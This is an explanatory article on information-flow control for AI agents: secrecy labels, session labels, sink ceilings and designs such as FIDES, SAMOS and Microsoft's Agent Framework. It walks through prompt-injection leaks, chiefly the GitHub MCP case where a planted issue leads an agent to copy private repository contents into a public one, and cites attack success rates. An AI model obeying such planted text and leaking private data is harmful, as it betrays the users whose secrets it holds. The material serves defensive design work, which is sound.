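# Confidentiality ceilings in AI agent systems, and how secret data gets past them through intermediaries

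## Agents, secret data and public outputs

A confidentiality ceiling is the most secret level of data that a tool may send out of an AI agent system. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, requests tool calls and reads the results. Many agents can both read private files and write to public places, so private text can become public if the model makes a mistake or follows instructions that somebody planted in something it read. One defence labels data by secrecy, tracks the most secret label the model has encountered in a session, and refuses calls to any outgoing tool whose ceiling is below that label. Microsoft's Agent Framework calls the setting for this ceiling `max_allowed_confidentiality`, and other systems use other names. The wider field, information flow control, is about fifty years old and began with military computers.

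### The agent loop and its tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer sends a description of the available tools with each query, and the model replies either in prose or with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the cycle. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far. If the model replies with a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer. Only the program can run tools, and it decides whether to carry out each request, so it is a natural place to refuse one.

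*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. For tracking secrets, the more useful terms are source, a tool that brings data into the session, and sink, one that sends data out or changes something outside. One tool can be both. A web search brings in text, but it may also leave a trace in a website's visitor statistics, as Costa and colleagues point out.

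Developers commonly connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. MCP defines hosts (the applications people use), clients (connectors inside a host) and servers (programs that offer tools and data). A host can run many clients, each with its own server, so one conversation can hold results from a mail server, a code repository and the open web. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, cites a count of more than 16,000 registered servers. MCP has an authorization specification, but Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe its permission scopes as coarse.

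The protocol also has no obvious place to keep a label for a whole session. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, and a server that needs to keep state between calls now passes a handle back and forth as an ordinary tool argument. The host, or a gateway between the host and the servers, therefore has to store the running label. Ntousakis built such a gateway before the revision, and it opened a new session whenever a client connected. A gateway like this probably now needs another way to detect where a session begins.

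### A leak with nothing broken

The program stores the conversation as separate messages from the developer, the user, the model and the tools, but it passes them to the model as one string of text. Everything in that string, called the context window, can influence what the model does next. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in data that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 observes that the attacker does not need to choose a particular victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes.

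In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used demo repositories to demonstrate such a leak through the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting site. A user gives an agent access to their public repository and their private one. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, and the attacker files one containing instructions for the agent. The user then asks the agent to deal with the open issues. In Ntousakis's retelling, the agent reads the planted issue, lists the user's repositories, opens the front-page file of each, including the private one, and writes what it found into the public repository.

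According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the proof of concept exploits no bug in the server, which works with the user's own account. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers regard the problem as architectural. A user who checked every action before approving it could have stopped the agent, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow".

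Ordinary access control does not help much here, because the user's account permitted every call in the chain, including reading the private file and writing to the public repository. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and in the GitHub case no check connected the read to the write.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Simon Willison describes the case as an example of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing. An accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it out, because, as Costa and colleagues note, models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

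In the GitHub leak, the source was the private file and the sink was the write to the public repository. The file's text lost its label when it entered the conversation with no mark of being private. This suggests refusing the write once the agent has read private data. Ntousakis's gateway instead refuses the earlier private *read*, because the session has already accessed public content. That stops the attack, but as a secrecy rule it seems backwards, since reading something public and then something private reveals nothing to anyone. The rule works here because the public content was also untrusted, but it also blocks every legitimate task in which a public issue requires reading private code.

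### A repository assistant

The running example is a simplified version of the GitHub setting. An assistant works for a small software team and has five tools, counting the two halves of the note store as one.

| Tool | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | returns an issue that anybody may have written | public, untrusted source |
| `read_file` | returns a file from the team's private repository | private source |
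| `translate` | returns a text in another language | transforms data |
| `save_note` / `read_note` | writes to and reads from an internal store | keeps data for later |
| `post_comment` | publishes a comment under an issue | public sink |

Suppose a team member asks the assistant to check the code and then answer an issue in the language of the person who filed it. This innocent, ordinary request already brings private code and a public comment into the same conversation. In the shortest leak, data goes straight from `read_file` to `post_comment`. In longer ones, it passes through `translate` first, or is saved in the note store one day and read back the next.

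### How often models still obey planted text

If models could be trained to ignore planted instructions, the deliberate version of this leak would go away, and recent models are much better at this than their predecessors. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they transferred well between models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% with fifteen. With fifteen tries, the success rate was 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies is loose, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public endpoints that may have had some.

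Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed lists of attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, so it also ran an automated attacker that had practised on the same coding scenarios against earlier models. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With a further layer that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the figures fell to 0.18% and 4 of 40. For the repository assistant, the number of scenarios breached is arguably more relevant than the share of successful attempts, because anybody can keep filing issues. Anthropic counters that real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

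The best result comes from browser use, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Anthropic picked those environments, so they are not a random sample of what an agent meets. Even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

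All these rates hold for one model, one set of safeguards and one collection of attacks, and somebody has to measure them again when any of those changes. They also exclude the model's own mistakes. A rule in the surrounding program, by contrast, depends only on how secret the data is and who can see the sink, so it gives the same result whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. Costa and colleagues tested such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data of agent tasks. With policy checks off, every agent design they ran, including their own, FIDES, allowed practical attacks. With appropriate policies on, FIDES stopped all the attacks in the benchmark.

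### Labels, their order and the join

A confidentiality label specifies who may read a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two labels, L for public and H for secret, with the order L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Information may move up the order but not down. For example, public text may go into a secret file, but secret text may not go into a public comment.

When a program makes new data out of old, the result takes the *join* of the old labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of the inputs. With two labels there is not much to work out:

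L ⊔ L = L,  L ⊔ H = H,  H ⊔ H = H.

In the repository assistant, the issue has label L and the private file has label H. A reply that draws on both has label H, even if nearly every word comes from the issue. `post_comment` publishes at L, and H ⊑ L is false, so the assistant must not post the reply.

Two levels are crude for a team whose members may see different things. A finer scheme uses as the label the set of people who may read the data. The order then runs against the size of the set, because fewer readers means a stricter label, and the join is the intersection. Costa and colleagues give the example of a document x that A, B and C may read and a document y that B, C and D may read. For anything derived from both,

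{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The combined text's reader set excludes A, who might otherwise see some of y, and D, who might otherwise see some of x. A message with this label may go to B, or to B and C, but not to B and D. Everyone may read a public issue, so combining it with another text leaves that text's reader set unchanged. Two files with no reader in common combine into a text that nobody may read, which is correct but not very useful.

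The join does not depend on the order of its inputs or on how often one repeats, and it is always at least as restrictive as every input. A program can therefore keep a single running label for a session and join it with the label of each new tool result, without storing the sequence of earlier labels.

The same label scheme works for trust. An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have written the data, with T for trusted, U for untrusted and T ⊑ U. A finer version lists the possible writers. Its join is the union of the lists, since anyone who could have written to either input could have influenced the result. Systems that check both trust and secrecy keep the two labels as a pair. The public issue is (U, L), and the private file is (T, H) if only the team can write to it. A reply made from both takes the more restrictive label in each position, which gives (U, H).

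### Military origins

The rule against moving information down the order comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked it out at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s for US Air Force computers shared by people with different clearances. Their model forbids a program to read above its level or write below it. The second rule, "no writing down", is meant for programs. It can't stop an officer with a secret clearance from talking, but a program the officer starts runs with the officer's clearance and may contain somebody else's code, which copies a secret file into an unclassified one. An agent that has read a planted issue is in nearly the same position, because it has the user's permissions and somebody else's instructions.

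In the mid-1970s, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the model's rules to protect trust instead of secrecy. Under his rules, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. One of his milder variants lets the program read any data but lowers its trust level to match any less trusted data it reads, which is very close to the running label of an agent session.

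Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the general theory. It showed that, under a few mild assumptions, any set of labels with an order on permitted flows and a rule for combining them forms a lattice, a structure in which every two labels have exactly one join. Secrecy levels, reader sets and pairs of secrecy and trust are all lattices, so one program can check flows for all of them. The program surrounding an agent can therefore apply "no writing down" by checking, before each outgoing call, that the join of the labels on everything the model has read does not lie above the highest label the sink accepts.

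## How a session label and a sink's ceiling stop a leak

The program around an agent can apply "no writing down" with two rules. Let S be the session label, which starts at public. Each time the model reads data with label ℓ, the program sets

S := S ⊔ ℓ.

Each time the model requests a call to a sink with ceiling c, the program runs the call only if

S ⊑ c.

After the model has read data with labels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, the session label S is their join, so S ⊑ c exactly when ℓᵢ ⊑ c for every i. Comparing S with the sink's ceiling c is therefore equivalent to comparing the label of every item the model has read with c, and a single item above the ceiling blocks the call.

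The program gives the model's output the label of the whole session, without looking at the wording of the call. This is often too strict, but the program doesn't have to work out which input a sentence came from.

The rules also work with reader sets. The ceiling is then the set of people the call would reach, and S ⊑ c means that all of them may read everything in the session. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, the session label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

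### The repository assistant, call by call

In the repository assistant, `post_comment` has a public ceiling and `save_note` has a private one, because only the team can read the notes. Suppose `translate` runs on the team's own servers, so its ceiling is also private. The assistant acknowledges an issue, checks the code, translates its answer, saves a note and then tries to post the answer.

| Step | Call | Label of the data, or ceiling of the sink | Session label afterwards | Decision |
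|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_issue` | data: public | public | run |
| 2 | `post_comment` (acknowledgement) | ceiling: public | public | run |
| 3 | `read_file` | data: private | private | run |
| 4 | `translate` (draft answer) | ceiling: private; data: private | private | run |
| 5 | `save_note` | ceiling: private | private | run |
| 6 | `post_comment` (translated answer) | ceiling: public | private | refuse |

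`post_comment` has the same ceiling in steps 2 and 6. The program refuses the second comment because the model read a private file in between. It would refuse even if the comment contained only a promise of a fix in the next release. Unlike in the GitHub leak, the session carries the private label from step 3 onwards, and the program compares that label with the ceiling in step 6 and stops the text at the sink.

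### Why rewording does not help

A filter that searches outgoing text for passages from private files would probably miss a translated passage, but translation cannot lower the session label S. If the model translates the text itself, it reads nothing new and S does not change. If it calls `translate`, the program joins the result's label to S. Even if `translate` wrongly returned its result as public, S would be private ⊔ public = private, because the model has already read the original. The same goes for summaries, paraphrases and any other processing, because only the first rule changes S, and that rule can only raise it.

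*SafeFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that tracks labels across several agents. Labels accumulate until an explicit release rule permits a particular outgoing action, and a model cannot clear them by writing an explanation. This seems right, since an attacker who can get a model to leak a file can presumably also get it to write a justification.

A system can also combine tracking with inspection of the text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which keeps a list of the protected records an agent has encountered and gives them all to a checker along with the outgoing text. The checker can compare the text with the originals, which gives it a chance of recognizing a paraphrase or a coded reference. It returns only one word, so that a refusal does not reveal anything about the records. Unlike the plain session label, FlowSeal can let harmless text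 out after a private read, but it then depends on the checker's judgement about each text.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released a version of the check in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces the feature, which is based on the FIDES design of Costa and colleagues and is experimental in the core Python package from version 1.3.0 on.

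The framework has three confidentiality levels. `public` data may go to any sink, `private` data is internal to the organization, and `user_identity`, the highest level, covers a single user's personal details, credentials and other secrets. Developers label each item that a source returns and set `max_allowed_confidentiality` on each sink. Microsoft suggests `public` for tools that publish externally, `private` for tools that write to internal stores, and `user_identity` only for tools that serve one user. One component of the framework raises the session's running label after a tool result arrives, and another compares that label with the sink's ceiling before the next call runs.

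Microsoft's worked example is similar to the repository assistant. An agent that sorts GitHub issues reads one containing a planted request for the project's credentials file. The program lets the agent read the file, labels the result private, and blocks the comment that would have published it. Microsoft is not quite consistent about whether reading the untrusted issue would have been enough to block the comment. The introduction to the launch post suggests that it would, but the step-by-step account gives the private label as the reason. The difference matters because an agent that could not comment after reading an untrusted issue could answer hardly any issues.

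By default, the program blocks a call that violates the policy and returns an error. If the developer switches on `approval_on_violation`, which overrides blocking, the program shows the user the name of the tool and the label that caused the problem, and asks whether to let the call through. If the developer switches off `enable_policy_enforcement`, the program still tracks labels but doesn't stop any calls. Microsoft recommends this dry run for teams adding the feature to an existing agent. They can check the audit log to see which calls the program would have refused, and turn enforcement on once there are few enough false alarms.

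Of these modes, only blocking leaves no decision to anyone during the session. In approval mode, a user who accepts a prompt personally lowers the data's confidentiality, perhaps without noticing. Microsoft calls its approvals coarse and is asking for ideas on how to explain to users why a prompt appeared.

The feature still appears to be experimental. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, covers releases up to version 1.26.0 of the Python package, dated 13 November 2026. That version adds an option that lets an application label messages that other components add to the conversation, and Microsoft calls this option experimental as well. The October and November notes do not announce a stable version. In June the feature existed only for Python, with a .NET version promised.

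These notes also list fixes to the code around the two rules. Since version 1.20.0, when an agent discovers new MCP tools during a session, their security labels apply before the agent can call them. Since version 1.25.0, an invalid policy setting on a tool leads to a refusal. When an application reloads a saved conversation, private text can return to the context window without its label, and a later public comment can then leak it. Version 1.26.0 fixes this by cautiously classifying reloaded messages that have no record of where they came from.

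### Refusing the read or refusing the write

SAMOS, the MCP gateway from Brown University and IBM that Ntousakis describes, uses only two levels, high and low, and attaches them to tools instead of individual pieces of data. Each tool has a read label for the sources it draws on and a write label for the places it writes to. A session starts low unless the user declares it high, and the gateway updates its level as tools run. Developers can also declare what a tool can do, such as access the network, open files or run other programs. A policy could then let data from a high tool pass to a low one only if the low tool has no access to files or the network. This refinement is sensible because a tool that can't reach anything outside has few ways to leak data.

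In the GitHub case, the Agent Framework would refuse the public write at the end, whereas SAMOS refuses the earlier private read.

| What the assistant does | Rule: refuse a public write after a private read | Rule: refuse a private read after a public read |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public issue and comments on it | finishes | finishes |
| Reads a public issue, then a private file, and reports to the team | finishes | stops at the file |
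| Reads a public issue, then a private file, and comments publicly | stops at the comment | stops at the file |
| Reads only a private file and comments publicly | stops at the comment | finishes, and may leak |

The last row shows an ordinary accidental leak, which refusing reads does not prevent. SAMOS has the write labels needed to stop the comment, but Ntousakis does not work through such a case. The write rule stops the leak and lets the assistant finish its report to the team, so it is better in both cases.

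The read rule has one advantage, which is that private text cannot leave through a sink that somebody forgot to label, or through a prompt that a tired user approves, if it never enters the session. Under the write rule, private text and an attacker's instructions can be in the same context window, and preventing a leak then depends entirely on the ceilings. For a few very sensitive files, it may be worth also refusing the read whenever the session contains text that strangers could have written.

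Refusing a read also requires knowing how secret the data is before the model sees it. One GitHub tool may read both public and private repositories, so a single label on the tool is not enough. Ntousakis proposes splitting the tool into a public and a private one, or changing it to report the repository's status with each result. With the second option, the gateway would have to fetch the file before it could refuse the read, and then withhold the file from the model. The problem is easier in the Agent Framework because the program doesn't need the label until the next outgoing call, and its source tools can check whether the repository is public and label each result accordingly.

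For tasks that need both confidential and public data, Ntousakis suggests as future work that an agent in a high session could start a separate low session, with a different agent, to fetch the public information. The only evidence for SAMOS is the GitHub case. Without a benchmark, nobody knows how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block or how well it would stop other attacks.

### What the check takes for granted

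The check can't stop a leak that bypasses it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a design where the model only proposes an action. A checker containing no language model compares the source's label with the sink's, and a trusted adapter then carries out the action. Their guarantee covers only tools that go through the checker and channels that have labels.

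In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues describe, a deterministic policy engine examines each call before it runs. The language model chooses which calls to request, and a confused model may request a bad one, but the engine's decision depends on the labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* claims that the model itself carries out all policy enforcement in FIDES, which does not match this design and would make the check as easy to fool as the model.

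Existing products do not yet send every call through such an engine. Microsoft has added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, but the built-in policies cover only selected tools from the GitHub MCP server. According to Releasebot, since October the Agent Framework has warned developers when its CodeAct tools, which run code written by the model, cannot support the enforcement.

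Some sinks are easy to overlook because they look like reading or plain text. A web search sends its search terms to an outside company. A link in the agent's answer can carry data to whoever runs the linked site. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels and allowing read-only tools that reach the open internet only when everything in the request is public. Under these rules, a web search by the repository assistant after step 3 would have to be refused, just as a public comment would.

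The labels must also be right when data enters. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are public. If a team member pastes a password into a request, a system built on this assumption leaves S at public, and the assistant may post the password in a comment. Letting users or the program mark such messages as private fixes this. The same failure occurs if a file tool returns private text without a label, since the Agent Framework treats unlabelled results as public by default.

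Finally, each ceiling has to match the sink's real audience. In the Agent Framework, a developer sets one ceiling for the whole tool, but a tool may reach different people on different calls. If `post_comment` can write to both public and private repositories, a `public` ceiling blocks harmless comments in the private ones, while a `private` ceiling lets private data leak into the public ones. Audiences also change when somebody joins a channel or makes a repository public. The level `private` does not distinguish between teams, so a note store open to the whole company would accept a file that only the personnel department may read.

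Reader sets solve most of this if the program looks up the audience at the time of the call. Microsoft's prototype policy for sending messages in Teams, its workplace chat product, does this for sessions that have read untrusted data. Before each message, it gets the channel's current member list from the server and checks whether everyone on it may read the content. If anyone may not, it prompts the user. This adds a request per message, which seems a small burden compared with the risk of an outdated ceiling.

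When all these assumptions hold, the check stops secret data from reaching the wrong sink, whether copied or reworded, but it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

### Label creep

The property that stops reworded secrets from leaking also makes the check block harmless messages. Once the assistant has read one private file, S is at least private for the rest of the session, and the assistant can't use any sink with a public ceiling. If a team member asks about a line of private code in the morning, the assistant can't thank somebody for an unrelated public bug report that afternoon in the same session. With reader sets, the restriction grows more gradually but can go further, because each new document may remove people from the set until only the user is left. This tendency of labels to rise until the program refuses most useful calls is called label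 creep.

Microsoft acknowledges the problem for untrusted content, which marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. The company is considering labels that apply to single messages, and labels that the program can lower when it summarizes an old conversation. Lowering labels this way would need care, because a summary of a private file is still private.

Costa and colleagues provide a rough measure of how many tasks a plain session label blocks. With policies enforced and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, FIDES, which can keep some data in variables hidden from the model, completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent that reads everything. With the reasoning model o1, the difference was 16%. So a plain session label blocks a noticeable number of tasks that a more careful design can complete safely. Both models are now old. The figures also combine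 the effects of secrecy and trust labels, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from confidentiality ceilings.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs a call draws on and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) defines label creep more narrowly, as the labels that the join attaches from inputs that do not flow into the call. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, its method removed 50.0% of this excess with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the planted text that caused them. That may be good enough for a warning system, but a confidentiality check loses considerable protection this way, because a missed flow can let private data out with a public label, and an attacker can try more than once.

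Label creep also weakens approval mode. Each unnecessary refusal adds another approval prompt, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming actions. A team that has approved twenty harmless comments since the morning's private read will probably approve the twenty-first without looking closely. Starting a new session resets the label without anyone's approval, but the assistant also loses everything harmless it had learned, including the issue it was supposed to answer.

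## Keeping the session label low without losing track of secrets

The session label S rises only when the model reads something above it. If an agent can move a private file without showing it to the model, the agent can still write to public sinks afterward. FIDES, the Microsoft design behind the Agent Framework's checks, does this by giving the model names for secret values instead of the values. A second group of methods starts from the full conversation and tries to work out which inputs a particular output depends on.

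### Names in place of values

In FIDES, the program checks the label ℓ of each tool result before passing anything to the model.

1. If ℓ ⊑ S, the model gets the result as usual, and S does not change.
2. Otherwise, the program creates a variable such as `#read_file_0`, stores the result there along with ℓ, and gives the model only the variable's name. S does not change in this case either.
3. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the program swaps the name for the stored value and compares the value's own label with the sink's ceiling. Anything the model wrote itself has the label S.
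4. The program labels the result of that call with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. It then goes back to step 1.
5. If the model needs to see a hidden value, it can ask to inspect the variable. The value then enters the conversation, and S becomes S ⊔ ℓ.

Suppose a team member asks the repository assistant to translate a private design document for a colleague, save the translation as a note, and tell the person who filed an issue that the team is working on it.

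| Step | Call | What the model gets back | Label of the argument, and ceiling | S afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_issue` | the issue's text | – | public | run |
| 2 | `read_file` | `#read_file_0` | – | public | run |
| 3 | `translate` with `#read_file_0` | `#translate_0` | private, private | public | run |
| 4 | `save_note` with `#translate_0` | a confirmation | private, private | public | run |
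| 5 | `post_comment` with "We're working on it" | a confirmation | public, public | public | run |
| 6 | `post_comment` with `#translate_0` | an error | private, public | public | refuse |

A plain session label would have stopped step 5, because the model would have read the document in step 2. Here the model has seen only the issue, two names and a confirmation, so it has no private text to put in a comment. In step 6, S is still public, and the program refuses the call only because of the argument's label.

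Tool results often have several fields, and a source can label each one separately. The program then hides only the fields above S, so the assistant might see a file's date but not its contents. The visible parts can reveal more than a developer expects. In one FIDES example, the agent finds the Slack channel with the fewest messages by counting the variables that stand for messages, without reading any of them. If both the messages and their number were secret, the source would have to label the whole list as secret so that the program would hide it behind a single variable name. Secret field names would need the same protection, because FIDES includes field names in its variable names.

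*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) moves the stored values out of the agent. A trusted gateway keeps them and gives the agent unpredictable reference IDs. The gateway records who may use each ID, in which session, until when and for which destinations. Only trusted components can exchange an ID for its value, so even an attacker with full control of the agent program can't use the ID to read the secret.

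The model still needs something to plan with, so the gateway also supplies a short summary, made by fixed rules without a language model. It keeps up to eight fields or items per container, cuts text off at 512 characters, and replaces identifiers such as email addresses and account numbers with tokens. Ma and Schmid openly treat these summaries as declassification. The 512-character limit seems generous, since a password fits easily within it, so keeping secrets out of the summary depends heavily on the rules about which fields to include.

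With OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the share of cases with a leak from 93.95% to 3.23% on AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems. The agent's success rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The drop in leaks is some of the more direct evidence that handles protect secrets, although it comes from a weak model.

### A second model that can only answer questions

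Hidden variables are enough for copying and forwarding, but not for summarizing the design document or saying whether the code contains the bug described in an issue. Inspecting the file would raise S, so FIDES offers a way to ask about it, based on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The model that plans the work sends a question and the names of some variables to a second, quarantined model, which reads the hidden values but has no tools. Its answer goes into a new variable whose label is the join of S and the labels of everything it read. A summary of the private document is therefore also private, and the assistant can save it as a note without reading it.

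Planted text can still mislead the quarantined model. For example, an email could cause it to return an empty summary. But the text can't make that model call a tool, and it never reaches the planning model.

Sometimes the planning model does need the answer, or the answer should go to the public. FIDES can restrict its format for these cases. The planning model specifies that the answer must be yes or no, or one item from a list, and the program prevents the quarantined model from generating anything else. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice from n items at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no fixed limit. FIDES adds the format to the label, so that a label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ) with the order

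yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

for the second part.

The repository assistant could use this to answer issues. The team prepares one reply confirming the bug, one reporting that the team can't reproduce it, and one asking for more details. The quarantined model reads the issue and the code and picks a reply. Its answer has the label (private, choice from a list), and the developer can write a policy that lets `post_comment` publish private data of this type but not private free text. The choice of reply then reveals at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about the code to the public. Somebody still has to decide whether this deliberate declassification is harmless, because a single bit can reveal whether a program has an exploitable flaw.

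FIDES joins the two parts of the label separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

Taken literally, this rule is too strict for the assistant. If the model reads a public issue, labeled (public, free text), and then inspects a yes-or-no answer about the code, labeled (private, yes/no), the session label becomes (private, free text), just as if the model had read the code. Recording the format of the private data separately would avoid this. The rule is also too lenient in one respect, because the label stays the same no matter how many yes-or-no answers the agent collects.

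The FIDES paper left restricted formats out of its main experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. So there are no measurements of how many more tasks an agent could complete with these formats, or how much information the formats would leak.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

How much this helps depends on how often an agent can work without reading the data. The FIDES paper sorts AgentDojo's 97 tasks into three groups. In the first, the agent only moves data, for example by forwarding three emails. In the second, a model has to process text, but the sequence of calls is clear in advance. In the third, the next step depends on what the data says, so the planning model has to see at least part of it. This third group makes up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

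The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and with policies enforced. The experiments are from 2025 and both models from 2024.

| Tasks | Plain session label, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Plain session label, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
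| Average of the four | 41.9 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

The gains of 8% and 16% mentioned earlier are percentage-point differences between these averages. Individual results varied widely. With GPT-4o, FIDES more than doubled the completion rate in Slack but did much worse than the plain label on travel tasks. Many of the travel tools were allowed to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the plain label blocked little, while GPT-4o made mistakes with the variables, such as confusing their names or making unnecessary calls. The reasoning model o1 handled the variables better, and most of the gap closed.

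A stricter version of FIDES, also tested, never let a model look inside a variable. It was the only design in the comparison that allowed no real attack even with the policy checks off, but with GPT-4o it completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the setting. Full FIDES completed 50% to 65% under the same conditions.

These figures are weak evidence about secrets. In the experiments, the program created variables only for untrusted data, never because a result was confidential. For most tools that send messages, the policy also let data past the confidentiality ceiling if no untrusted text had influenced the call. The results show that an agent can do useful work with hidden values, but not how many tasks it would complete if the hidden values were the private ones and every ceiling was strict. I expect a similar pattern, with large gains where agents mostly move data and small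 gains where they must read it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Telling the agent about the rules

The planning model in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may inspect a variable it didn't need to see and find out only later that it can no longer use a tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, an agent built on top of FIDES to fix this. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent keeps track of its own session label. Before it inspects a variable, the agent has to explain why and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

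It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which raises the data's trust label. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The equivalent for secrets would be asking the user to declassify a value. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether private information may be sent out depends heavily on the situation, and they think approving individual calls accounts for that better. This seems right for the repository assistant too, since a developer might be happy for a comment to quote one line of code but not want the whole file made public.

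Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates alone understate the value of designs like FIDES. Existing products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential actions, and a policy check removes the need for many of these requests. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs over all the tasks it completes, and measure the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. At k = 0, the agent completes the task without any approvals. Their results on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

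| Model | Completed with no approvals: plain label | FIDES | PRUDENTIA | Total approvals: plain label | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the tasks without any help, and 80.0% with unlimited approvals. An agent with no labels, which asked before every consequential action, completed 72.3% and needed 52 approvals. So with a good enough model, the security checks barely reduce the number of completed tasks and spare the user many approvals. GPT-4o, however, did worse with PRUDENTIA than with plain FIDES, presumably because it couldn't make good use of the extra instructions. The approval totals count only completed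 tasks, so an agent that fails often also needs fewer approvals, which makes FIDES look somewhat better than it is in the GPT-4o row.

PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It blocked every attack and needed no approvals, whereas planted text diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user's tasks were only to upvote or comment on a post, and the agent could do both without looking at anything hidden.

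With GPT-4o, the only model for which Kolluri and colleagues estimate prices, the extra planning made an average task cost four to ten times as much as with a plain session label. That was still at most about 6 cents, and they hadn't tried to reduce it. The caveat about secrecy also applies to PRUDENTIA, because it uses the same policies as FIDES and hides only untrusted data.

### Judging which inputs mattered

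Hidden variables require the agent to decide in advance what it will look at. Influence-based labelling instead bases each output's label on the parts of the conversation that the output needs. If the private file made no difference to a comment, the comment shouldn't need a private label.

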